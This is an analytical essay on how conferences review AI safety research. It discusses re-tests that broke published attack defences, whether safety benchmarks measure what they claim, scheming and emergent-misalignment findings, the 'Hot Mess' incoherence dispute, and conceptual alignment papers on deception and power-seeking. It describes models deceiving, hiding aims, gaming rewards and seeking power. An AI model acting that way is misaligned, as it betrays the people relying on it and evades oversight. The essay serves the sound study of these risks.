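Claims that a threat is unrealistic can also go out of date. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites work by Apruzzese and others that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to attack such software. It argues that expensive defences against these attacks therefore make little sense. That may well still be true in 2026. But if AI agents can now do some of the skilled work that used to make these attacks expensive, the evidence from 2022 and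 2023 needs checking again.

The absence of incidents is stronger evidence that a threat is unrealistic when there has been more opportunity for incidents to occur. Spammers and phishers have had strong reasons to evade detectors for many years, so if they don't seem to use gradients, simpler methods probably suit them better. The record is much shorter for AI systems that can plan and act over long periods. Until recently, the absence of attacks by such systems mostly showed that they weren't capable of them. Gilmer and colleagues recommend considering hypothetical threats but favouring situations that have some basis in the real world. This is sensible advice for security, but applying it to risks from future systems would favour whichever threats happen to appear first.

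### Questions for a general reviewer

General reviewers can do a lot without knowing how likely a threat is. The following questions draw on Gilmer and colleagues' recommendations and the disputes above. A careful reader can answer them from the paper or with common sense.

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Which real system, or which future situation, is the paper about? | The introduction mentions "security" or "catastrophe" and never returns to it |
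| What can the attacker or the AI system see and do? | The experiment allows more, or less, than the threat model states |
| Is there an easier way to cause the same harm? | Someone could knock the sign over |
| Does the defence make ordinary performance worse? | The authors don't say how common attacks must be to justify the cost |
| Which steps towards the harm happened in the experiment, and which did the researchers insert? | The conclusion treats an inserted step as a finding |
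| Would any experiment or conclusion change without the threat story? | Only the introduction would change |

These questions would help a general reviewer assess the invented paper on deceptive answers. The reviewer could ask whether the authors use "deceptive" to mean misleading customers or concealing aims. If they mean concealing aims, the reviewer could point out that nothing in the experiment gave the small model any aims to conceal. The authors would then have to narrow their claim or explain why the result matters anyway.

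A general reviewer usually lacks the information to answer other questions, such as how much access outsiders get to systems of this kind and what resources the attack would take. Grosse and colleagues had to survey practitioners to learn about access, and Apruzzese and colleagues needed data from a company to learn how attackers behave. A specialist may know whether another field has already found the same result under a different name, or whether anything like the threat has happened since the authors submitted the paper. A general reviewer could at least search for this.

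Even specialists haven't settled some questions about threats from future systems, such as how likely a model trained in the usual way is to develop hidden aims, or whether a small model's behaviour is evidence of how a much more capable one would behave. A general reviewer who can't answer these questions can still tell the area chair so, which is more useful than an unexplained low score for significance.

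## Can reviewers tell whether a safety claim generalises?

Researchers can only test a safety method on some models, in some settings and against some attackers. Reviewers have to judge whether the result would hold elsewhere, and they seldom find out whether they were right. Defences against attacks are the main exception, because other researchers have tried to break published defences.

### Published defences that later failed

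Three re-tests of defences have become standard references. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined image-model defences from papers ICLR had just accepted. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) did the same for papers from several conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined defences for language models.

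| Re-test | Defences | Where they had appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | ICLR 2018 | 7 circumvented |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | All 13 circumvented |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Conferences, preprints, company products and a web page | None robust; attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most |

Most of the ICLR failures were severe. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks. The seventh failed only partly, keeping 55%.

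The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested are the most worrying for peer review, because the original papers already included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to beat the particular defence. A reviewer who knew to ask for one would have found it and might have been satisfied. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that such tests can't be automated. A reviewer therefore can't establish whether a defence works by running a standard program.

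The tests of the language-model defences had often been weaker. Many researchers had used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general attack program that they hadn't adapted to the defence. One defence let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark and 96% in the re-test. But this study is weaker evidence about reviewers than its count suggests, because its reference list gives a peer-reviewed venue for only four of the twelve defences. The attackers got past all four. One had appeared at a leading security conference, so reviewers who presumably knew a good deal about attackers had missed the weakness too.

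### How far to trust the record

Researchers choose which defences to re-test, and they may prefer those that look weak. They may also drop a defence that they fail to break. Let *f* be the share of all published defences that would fail, and let *w* and *s* be the chances that a weak or a sound defence ends up in a published re-test. The share of failures among re-tests is then

$$\frac{f\,w}{f\,w+(1-f)\,s}$$

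If half of all defences would fail a re-test, and those defences are four times as likely to be re-tested as the others, then 80% of re-tested defences will fail and the published record will greatly exaggerate the problem. Selection that strong doesn't easily explain the two later studies, though. With an 80% failure rate, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be about 0.4% if each defence were an independent draw.

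Athalye and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they took the defences from a single conference and reported the two they did not break. But they covered only nine papers. If those were a random sample of such papers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

Nicholas Carlini also coauthored all three re-tests. The record therefore partly reflects what some of the field's most experienced attackers can do with plenty of time. A reviewer with several papers and four weeks could not test a defence nearly as thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large amounts of computing power and did not try to find out how much they needed to break each defence. Their results refute claims that a defence withstands a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a filter that stops careless attackers may still be worth having.

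Nasr and colleagues warn that defences reporting near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. A general reviewer used to ordinary benchmarks would tend to see such a result as strong evidence, but it mainly shows that the defence handles attacks its designers could have studied in advance. Nasr and colleagues think an evaluation should "try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail". A reviewer can ask how many hours the team spent attacking its own method, whether anyone outside the team tried, and whether others can download the system and attack it. Human attackers are still worth including, since on a selected set of cases an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while contestants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

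Some claims about defences have held up, but they are narrow. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, still works for image models. But it doesn't generalise to other threat models, and it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for changes smaller than the eye could notice. A reviewer has more reason to believe a paper that states such limits than one that only calls its method robust.

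### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A defence at least has a clear test of failure, which is whether an attacker gets through. Many other safety claims concern properties that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or a tendency to seek power. Researchers choose a test to stand in for the property, so the claim depends on construct validity, meaning whether the test measures that property. A model can do well on an honesty test because it has become more honest, because it knows more facts, or because it has learned the style of answer that the scorer prefers.

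Reviewers at leading conferences accept many benchmarks with doubtful construct validity. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from machine learning and language-processing conferences. They found that benchmark designers often used vague or disputed definitions of what they wanted to measure. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The study covers benchmarks in general and doesn't show whether safety benchmarks are better or worse than the rest.

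Ren and colleagues (2024) offer a check made for safety tests in *Safetywashing*. Their concern is that a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. They take a group of models and collect each model's scores on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and combine them into one capability score:

$$c_m=\sum_j w_j\,z_{m,j}$$

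where *z* is the score of model *m* on test *j*, and the weights *w* are those that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then rank the models by capability and again by the safety test, and calculate how well the rankings agree. Without ties, this rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models stand in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 0.9. If the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the sum is 26 and ρ is −0.3.

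Ren and colleagues found that scores on several popular safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with model capability. Scores on tests of social bias mostly did not. When the correlation is high, a better score may only mean that the model is more capable, and developers have plenty of other reasons to build more capable models.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is invalid. More capable models may really make fewer false statements, which benefits their users. The check compares different models, while many safety papers compare one model before and after training. Reviewers of those papers need to know whether the new training also changed the model's general ability. General reviewers are well placed to ask for this because it takes no knowledge of the risk.

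### Claims that a model has a dangerous tendency

Construct validity is harder to judge when researchers report that a model schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, but critics later argued that the animals were often responding to cues from their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming similarly rely on anecdotes, describe models in human terms and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

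A single clear example is enough to establish that a model *can* do something, just as one working attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. A paper that claims models tend to scheme also needs evidence of how often they do it and what happens without the supposed motive. It's also possible that the example wasn't scheming at all. If a model was told to pursue a goal at any cost and then deceived someone, it may only have been following instructions.

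*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which appeared at ICML and later in *Nature*, made a surprising claim that other researchers then tested more widely. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should rule over people, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only about 6% of the time on a broader set fixed in advance. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

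A reviewer could have wondered whether this effect was specific to one model or dataset. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. They found it in models from several developers, including some models with only half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training an affected model on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. The effect therefore extends well beyond the original experiment, but ordinary further training may remove it. None of this work shows that a model that praises AI rule in a chat would act on that view if it could.

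### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The paper came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and ICLR 2026 accepted it as a poster. It led to a public dispute that year over its central term.

Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same question at least 30 times. They split its errors into bias, which is how far the average answer lies from the correct one, and variance, which is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

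$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error due to variance. In larger models, this share was smaller on easy questions and somewhat larger on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They concluded that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

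The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that is almost never wrong can count as extremely incoherent. The invented examples below show how this happens, using the squared-error version of the measure, one of three that Hägele and colleagues tried, on a question with four options of which A is correct.

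| The model's answers | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 70% of the time, B, C and D 10% each | 0.60 | 80% |
| A 97% of the time, B, C and D 1% each | 0.06 | 98% |
| A 97% of the time, B 3% | 0.06 | 97% |

The model in the third row is ten times more accurate than the one in the second, yet it gets a higher incoherence score. The last row matters more for safety. If B were an act of sabotage, the model in that row would output B every time it failed, but its failures would still count as almost entirely incoherent because they are rare.

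Members of the team agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. They revised the accompanying blog post, which one of them said they had written much more hastily than the paper. The current version of the paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and its abstract keeps the conclusion about industrial accidents.

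They also defended their work by saying that they had asked what failures look like when they occur, which a falling error rate doesn't answer. In their view, a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. As the last row of the table shows, this is true only if the schemer acts on its aims most of the times it meets the same situation. They also argued that trends measured in small models have often predicted the behaviour of large ones, and said they trust such trends more than thought experiments.

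One commenter gave a better argument for the link to alignment than the paper does. A system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way repeatedly, so scattered failures are some evidence that a system is not doing this. The same commenter thought a fair summary would call the result extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

Other critics accepted the measure for the sake of argument and questioned the experiment. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues had compared attempts with longer and shorter reasoning at the same question. The longer attempts still had a larger share of variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could justify any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak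 evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, blames the review process. She argues that machine learning reviewers check whether the mathematics is right but not whether it supports the concepts built on it. Kinne has a stake in the argument because she founded a company with its own method for detecting AI failures. She also cites none of the paper's reviews. Her claim is too general, since some reviewers in Jin's sample of safety papers did ask how a simulated test related to real-world risk.

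A careful general reviewer could have found much of the problem in the paper itself. Hägele and colleagues write that their measure needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. They also believe the training goals for their tasks were essentially right, and worry that bias would dominate if the goals were wrong. A wrong training goal is one of the main ways an AI system might come to pursue something harmful. The experiments therefore leave out a case that matters greatly for the conclusion, and a reviewer could have asked for a test of a model trained on a deliberately faulty goal.

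### Why conferences seldom publish corrections

After criticism online, Hägele and colleagues corrected their wording in a new version of *The Hot Mess of AI* and on their blog. ICLR's page for the paper still has the old abstract, which includes the word "incoherence". Large machine learning conferences generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to a paper and no permanent editors who could withdraw the paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that authors decide whether to correct or withdraw their papers.

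Critics have little reason to do the work themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticised, and occasionally have ties to it. Reviewers may also expect a critic to supply a better method, although a claim can be wrong even if no better method exists. Critics then turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks what they write and few later readers find it. One published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has about 2% as many citations as the original.

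Vague claims are especially hard to correct. Schaeffer and colleagues recall a dispute over InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. Carlini complained that its designers called it private without saying what that meant, so nobody could write a paper that broke it. A safety paper's claim to make AI "less deceptive" is just as hard to refute if the paper doesn't define the term, which is one reason for reviewers to insist on a definition before publication.

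Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for papers that refute or criticise earlier work. Its reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim and changes what the field should believe. The criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues cite as a precedent the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, which was created partly because the main track gave too little incentive for that kind of work.

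They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal and discuss several objections. One is that important critiques can already get into the main tracks. The defence re-tests support this, since ICML published the 2018 one and NeurIPS the 2020 one. But both re-tests covered many papers and supported a general lesson about testing, which a critique of a single safety paper usually can't do. Another objection is that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions.

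Refutations can also be wrong. Researchers who re-tested a defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Such errors are a good reason to review critiques carefully rather than leave them on social media, where nobody has to review them. A larger limitation is that critics would probably concentrate on famous papers, so most safety papers would still depend on the judgement of their original reviewers.

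### Further tests for the invented paper

In the invented paper, a new training method lowers the share of deceptive answers from 30% to 5% in one small model on one test set. The record of defences and the disputes over measurement suggest several tests a reviewer could request.

| Doubt | Test to ask for | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The method only fits this test set | New questions about other kinds of deception, written by people who haven't seen the method | The rate stays near 30% |
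| The model was making mistakes, not deceiving | Ask for the same facts in a neutral way, with nothing to gain from a false answer | The model gets most of them wrong there too |
| Any extra training would have helped | Give a comparison model equally long training on ordinary data, and measure the general ability of both | The comparison model improves as much |
| The deception is still there but harder to trigger | Have people who know the method try to bring it back | They succeed within a few hours |
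| The model has learned to hide its deception | Train a model to deceive only after a certain cue, apply the method without the cue, then show the cue | The deception returns |
| The result is particular to one small model | Repeat it at several sizes and with a model from another developer | The benefit shrinks as models grow |
| Later training undoes it | Fine-tune the model on an unrelated task and test again | The rate climbs back |

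Asking for the same facts in a neutral way takes little work and could change the result. Suppose a model gave deceptive answers to 60 of 200 test questions before the training and to 10 after it. Suppose it also got 45 of those 60 questions wrong when asked neutrally, but only 2 of the later 10. Then the method reduced plain errors from 45 to 2 and possible deception from 15 to 8, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The method would be good for teaching facts, but there would be little evidence about its effect on deception.

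The test with a planted cue most closely matches the concern about concealment, but the researchers insert the deception themselves, as in *Sleeper Agents*. They can't claim that their method removes hidden deception in general if this deception survives, and if it disappears, they have evidence about only one planted behaviour.

No reviewer should demand all seven tests, because authors have little time during the response period and some tests need far more computing power than a small university group has. Reviewers should choose tests based on what the authors claim. For a paper about chatbots that mislead customers, new questions and the neutral comparison may be enough. Authors who claim to make future AI systems less deceptive also need the planted cue and the larger models. If they can't run those tests, they can still claim that their method reduces one small model's false answers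 on one test, and the reviewer can then judge whether that result is worth publishing.

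## How do conceptual and agenda-setting papers fare?

Authors can often answer a reviewer's doubts about an experimental safety paper by running another test, but this usually isn't possible for a conceptual paper, which contributes a definition, an argument, a problem statement or a research agenda. Much early work on AI alignment was conceptual because researchers were writing about systems that nobody had built yet. Conferences accept conceptual papers, but their reviewers are more used to papers that propose a method and show that it beats earlier ones on a standard test.

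### Where the expectation of benchmark gains comes from

Reviewers, who are generally unpaid, have to compare contributions that have little in common, such as a new dataset and a new training method. Benchmarks make this easier. If a new system scores 81% on a test where the best earlier system scored 79%, anyone can see the improvement. Some reviewers look for a new best result, known as the state of the art, in every paper.

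Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied which qualities researchers present as valuable. They took the 100 most cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each one sentence by sentence. They started from seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and labelled every sentence that presented one of these values as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. The team also graded how well the authors connected their project to a need in society:

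| Connection to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% |
| Mentioned but not justified | 17% |
| Somewhat justified | 11% |
| Rigorously justified | 4% |

The case for a safety paper depends on its connection to a harm, but in 85% of these influential papers the authors didn't justify a connection to any social need. A researcher who learned the field from them would have had little practice in judging such connections. Authors who mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely returned to them. Authors usually claimed technical novelty, and Birhane and colleagues found very few who offered a new philosophical argument or a synthesis as their contribution.

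"Performance" in these papers consistently meant accuracy averaged over individual predictions. A system like the one in the example, which fails once in a billion times, can have a high average and still have the kind of failure that safety researchers worry about.

Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers and agreed well on each paper's connection to society and moderately well on its values. The study is partly out of date, since its newest papers are from 2019. It also covers only accepted papers that became famous, so it can't show what reviewers rejected. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win reviewers over, so the papers indicate what authors think reviewers want. That is plausible, but it is indirect evidence about the reviewers.

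Language research provides more direct evidence. *Reviewing Advice*, from the organisers of the Association for Computational Linguistics' (ACL) 2021 conference, told reviewers not to reject papers just because their results fell short of the state of the art. It reported that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short. It also told reviewers not to accept a paper merely because its results beat the state of the art.

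ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for the association's conferences, now includes this objection in a list of 14 common problems with reviews. Several others on the list could affect a conceptual paper:

| Reviewer's objection | Advice in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The results do not surpass the state of the art | This doesn't matter unless the authors claim that they do |
| Nothing like this exists in the literature | More novel papers tend to be harder to publish, and reviewers may be too conservative |
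| The paper doesn't use my preferred method | The field also needs surveys, theory and position papers |
| The authors could run another experiment | This is a weakness only if their claim depends on it |

Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, reviewers should also adjust their expectations to the type of paper before criticising it. A reviewer who expects a long paper with experiments may mark down anything else simply for being different. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews with such problems to the area chair. The organisers probably wouldn't have taken these steps if such objections were rare, but the guidelines don't show how common they are or how many rejections they cause. The guidelines also don't apply to ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR.

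Even under the advice on extra experiments, conceptual papers still need to provide evidence. Someone who claims that today's models already conceal their aims needs to show it, but an argument that a certain test couldn't detect concealment may not require an experiment.

### An argument on ICML's rating scale

Suppose a researcher reads the invented paper on deceptive answers and responds with a paper that contains only an argument. Let *h* be an honest model and *c* a model that conceals its aims. If *c* can recognise every question in the test set *T*, it can answer all of them just as *h* would, and then

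$$c(x)=h(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in T \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_T(c)=s_T(h)$$

where *s_T* is any score calculated only from the answers to *T*. No such score can tell the two models apart, however many questions the test contains. The author concludes that researchers need either questions that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use or a way to examine the model's internal workings, and sets out a research agenda for both.

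This paper has no evaluation and no experiment to reproduce, so a reviewer who reads ICML's main-track scale literally can't give it more than a 4 and could justify a 2. A reviewer who finds the equation obvious might consider the result well known and give it a 1.

The separate ratings also cause trouble. A reviewer rating soundness can't dispute the equation, but the argument matters only if models can recognise test questions, which is an empirical matter. The significance rating will depend heavily on whether the reviewer thinks a model might ever conceal its aims. A general reviewer might rate the paper's originality higher than a specialist who has read the same argument in forum posts.

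If four reviewers give a conceptual paper with no evaluation scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, the mean is 3.25, about the average for ICML 2026. The area chair would have to decide whether the lack of an evaluation is a flaw or is normal for this kind of paper.

A more generous reviewer could adapt the criteria. An author can evaluate an argument by testing it against the best counterexamples, such as a model that recognises only half the questions. An argument is reproducible if a reader can restate every step and reach the same conclusion. ICML's wording allows this reading but doesn't suggest it.

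### The rejection of a well-known alignment paper

The best-known case of a conceptual safety paper in peer review is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024). They argue that if developers train artificial general intelligence (AGI) as they train today's most capable models, it could learn to deceive them, acquire goals of its own and seek power to achieve those goals. They use AGI to mean AI that surpasses people at many critical tasks. Each of the three main steps in their argument starts from something researchers have observed or can easily accept, then extends it to future systems.

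| Step | Support | What the reader still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Models exploit flaws in how people reward them | A system trained to grab a ball with a claw put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to hold the ball | Future models will understand their training well enough to do this deliberately |
| Models learn goals that carry over to new situations | InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French | Some goals will extend over long periods and large parts of the world |
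| Models seek power | Resources and survival help with a wide range of goals | The models' goals will be ambitious enough to bring them into serious conflict with people |

The paper appeared on the preprint site arXiv in August 2022. According to the blog post *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, the reviewers liked it, but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". The post doesn't name the conference, but *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, an archived thread on a forum that ridicules this kind of research, identifies it as ICML. The thread quotes a tweet in which Ngo says he was told that ICML allows position papers but that this one was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

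This evidence is second-hand, and both accounts probably go back to the paper's own authors, so the area chair's side is missing. If the accounts are right, the reviewers were willing to accept the argument, whatever they knew about AI risk, but the more senior area chair was not. Someone on the hostile forum found this worrying and suspected that the reviewers had understood the paper and approved of it.

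The forum thread also quotes ICML's criteria at the time, under which reviewers judged results on how far they had been objectively established "and/or" on their potential for scientific and technological impact. The writer thinks the paper plainly failed to meet these criteria. But the "or" would let a paper qualify on potential impact alone, and the reported reason for rejection concerns only whether the results were objectively established.

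"Speculative" is also a vague objection. The chair may have considered AGI too unlikely or too distant to write about, or may have accepted the premise but found a gap in the argument. Authors can fill a gap, but they can do little to satisfy a reader who doesn't expect AGI to exist.

### Did review improve the paper?

ICLR published the paper in 2024. Its versions differ in tone. Ngo's early text from 2022 is an introduction for people familiar with machine learning and warns that, without substantial action, AGIs will likely pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human perspective. The forum thread quotes the abstract of the version submitted to ICML, which outlines how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world".

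The abstract of the ICLR version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* omits that line. It describes the work as a position paper that examines the "technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems", and ends with the warning that such systems may appear aligned when they are not. This claim is narrower, and reviewers can see from the label what kind of paper they are reading. Someone who had called the earlier version speculative would probably have found this one easier to accept.

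The rejection may have prompted these changes, but we can't tell from the texts alone. A later revision restores the sentence about human control and adds more direct evidence published up to early 2025. The authors evidently still considered the loss of control important to their case. The added evidence strengthens the paper, but it came from new research on AI models, so reviewers could not have supplied it in 2023.

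Luck may also explain much of the difference between the two decisions. The duplicate committees at NeurIPS showed that one panel can easily reject the same text that another accepts. The opposite decisions on this paper are therefore weak evidence that ICLR's reviewers understood alignment better than ICML's, or that the revision persuaded them.

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* shows that a critic can do much more with such a paper than call it speculative. The blogger accepts Ngo and colleagues' examples of models exploiting their rewards but finds their argument weaker on goals of very broad scope. Ngo and colleagues point out that humans evolved to seek the approval of small groups, and that some now seek it from the whole world or from later generations. The blogger replies that humanity is a single case, and that nobody knows exactly why people developed such ambitions.

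The blogger also questions the step to power-seeking, arguing that a system will seek unlimited power only if it already has a goal that calls for it, and that the paper's evidence for such goals is thin. A father who wants to look after his children, for example, needs some money but doesn't need to own everything. Similarly, an AI trained to run a company might do only that. The blogger concludes that the paper is good and deserves serious academic discussion, but would have liked it to state which theories it used to draw conclusions about future systems from present evidence.

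Ngo and colleagues could respond to this criticism by giving more evidence for broad goals or by making a weaker claim. But the blogger also wanted a concrete story of how these mechanisms would lead to disaster, and supplied one that runs from 2024 to beyond 2030. The blogger concedes that an editorial board which found the original too speculative wouldn't like the story either. A specialist may want a detailed threat model to check the reasoning, while a general reviewer may see every extra detail as another guess.

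### Theorems about power-seeking

A conceptual claim may be easier to publish if researchers can turn it into mathematics. For example, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., NeurIPS 2021) formalises the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

A small invented example shows how such a result works. An agent can enter room A and stay there for good, or enter a corridor that leads to rooms B, C and D, where it would also have to stay. Someone assigns each room a random reward from the same distribution, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy takes the corridor three times out of four. If the corridor leads to *k* rooms, the probability is

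$$P(\text{corridor})=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With 99 rooms, it is 99%. The agent goes to the corridor because more of the places it might want to reach lie that way, not because it values the corridor itself. In this sense, it tends to choose the option that gives it more power.

Reviewers can check a proof of this kind without any view on AI risk, but judging whether it applies to real systems is harder. The example assumes that rewards are random and that the agent finds the best policy. In practice, developers choose rewards for a purpose, and a trained model may repeat behaviour that was rewarded in training without maximising anything.

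In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner later wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the widespread idea that reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, produces systems that try to maximise reward. He thought a mistaken picture of how AI systems turn out had led him to work on the theorems, so his doubt was about the relevance of the threat model rather than the correctness of the proofs.

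Turner's change of mind shows that a safety paper can meet a conference's technical standards even if its lead author later doubts that it addresses the real problem. A general reviewer would have struggled to anticipate that doubt in 2021, when Turner himself had not. His change of mind doesn't settle the matter, though, because other researchers may still think that very capable systems will be close enough to optimal for the theorems to apply.

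Turner's essay also gives some support to the ICML chair who wanted less speculation. He argues that years of speculation based on incorrect assumptions produced a set of speculative problems, and that this confusion still influences what researchers study, even if they never agreed with the original writers. If he is right, an influential conceptual paper with a false premise can waste a lot of other people's time. Requiring experiments would filter out some of these papers, but it would also exclude sound arguments about systems that nobody can test yet.

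### What the famous cases leave out

Both of these papers are poor guides to what usually happens. Ngo worked at OpenAI, had a large enough audience for his complaint to start a forum thread, and eventually got the paper into a leading conference. An unknown student whose conceptual paper is rejected three times may give up, and nobody will write about it. Bad conceptual papers that reviewers rightly rejected don't become famous either. Well-known cases alone can therefore make reviewers seem more hostile to good ideas than they are, or hide how many good ideas they rejected.

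Nobody appears to have published an acceptance rate for conceptual safety papers. ICLR would be a good place to measure it, because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. A researcher could sort several years of safety submissions into conceptual and experimental papers without looking at the decisions, then compare the two groups' acceptance rates. The comparison would still miss papers that were never submitted because their authors expected rejection.

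A lower acceptance rate for conceptual papers wouldn't prove that reviewers are biased against them. If the conference accepted 30% of experimental papers and 15% of conceptual ones, reviewers might have undervalued the conceptual papers, or those papers might have been worse on average. Conceptual papers may attract more careless submissions, since writing an opinion takes less work than running an experiment. To tell which explanation is right, the researcher would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same reviewers. Later citations are an obvious candidate, but they measure influence, and Turner's case shows that an influential paper isn't necessarily correct.

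### Position paper tracks and the arXiv rule

Conferences have since made more room for papers that argue a position. ICML introduced a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. ICML's form for position papers mentions risks, so reviewers have a natural place to consider the harm that a safety argument is about. The track is still small at ICML, where only about 3% of 2026 submissions were outside the main track.

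This route would suit the invented paper on test sets much better than the main track. The author could state the position that tests made of recognisable questions can't rule out concealment, and reviewers could focus on whether the argument supports it.

The track doesn't suit every conceptual paper, though. A paper that carefully defines deception doesn't necessarily argue for a view, and its author may have to add a recommendation that is less interesting than the definition. A paper that combines an argument with a small experiment could go to either track, and reviewers in each might think it belonged in the other. If the same kinds of people review for both tracks, they also won't learn about the risk from a new review form. A reviewer who has never heard of instrumental convergence will still struggle with Ngo and colleagues' third step. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces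 a planned specialist journal, which would be another option for conceptual papers.

Peer review became more important for computer science position papers in October 2025, when arXiv began taking them only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Ngo's paper circulated on arXiv for well over a year before ICLR published it. If arXiv's moderators classed a similar paper as a position paper today, its authors could share it only on forums and other websites until a journal or conference accepted it.

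The rule protects readers from the many hastily written opinion pieces that language models have made easy to produce. But it also gives conference reviewers control over a channel that authors could previously use without reviewers' approval. If reviewers misjudge unfamiliar arguments, their mistakes will now keep more of those arguments out of the place where machine learning researchers look for new work.

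### Conferences or forum posts?

Many safety researchers have never submitted a paper to a conference. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Such researchers often self-publish online, where their posts can keep up with new models.

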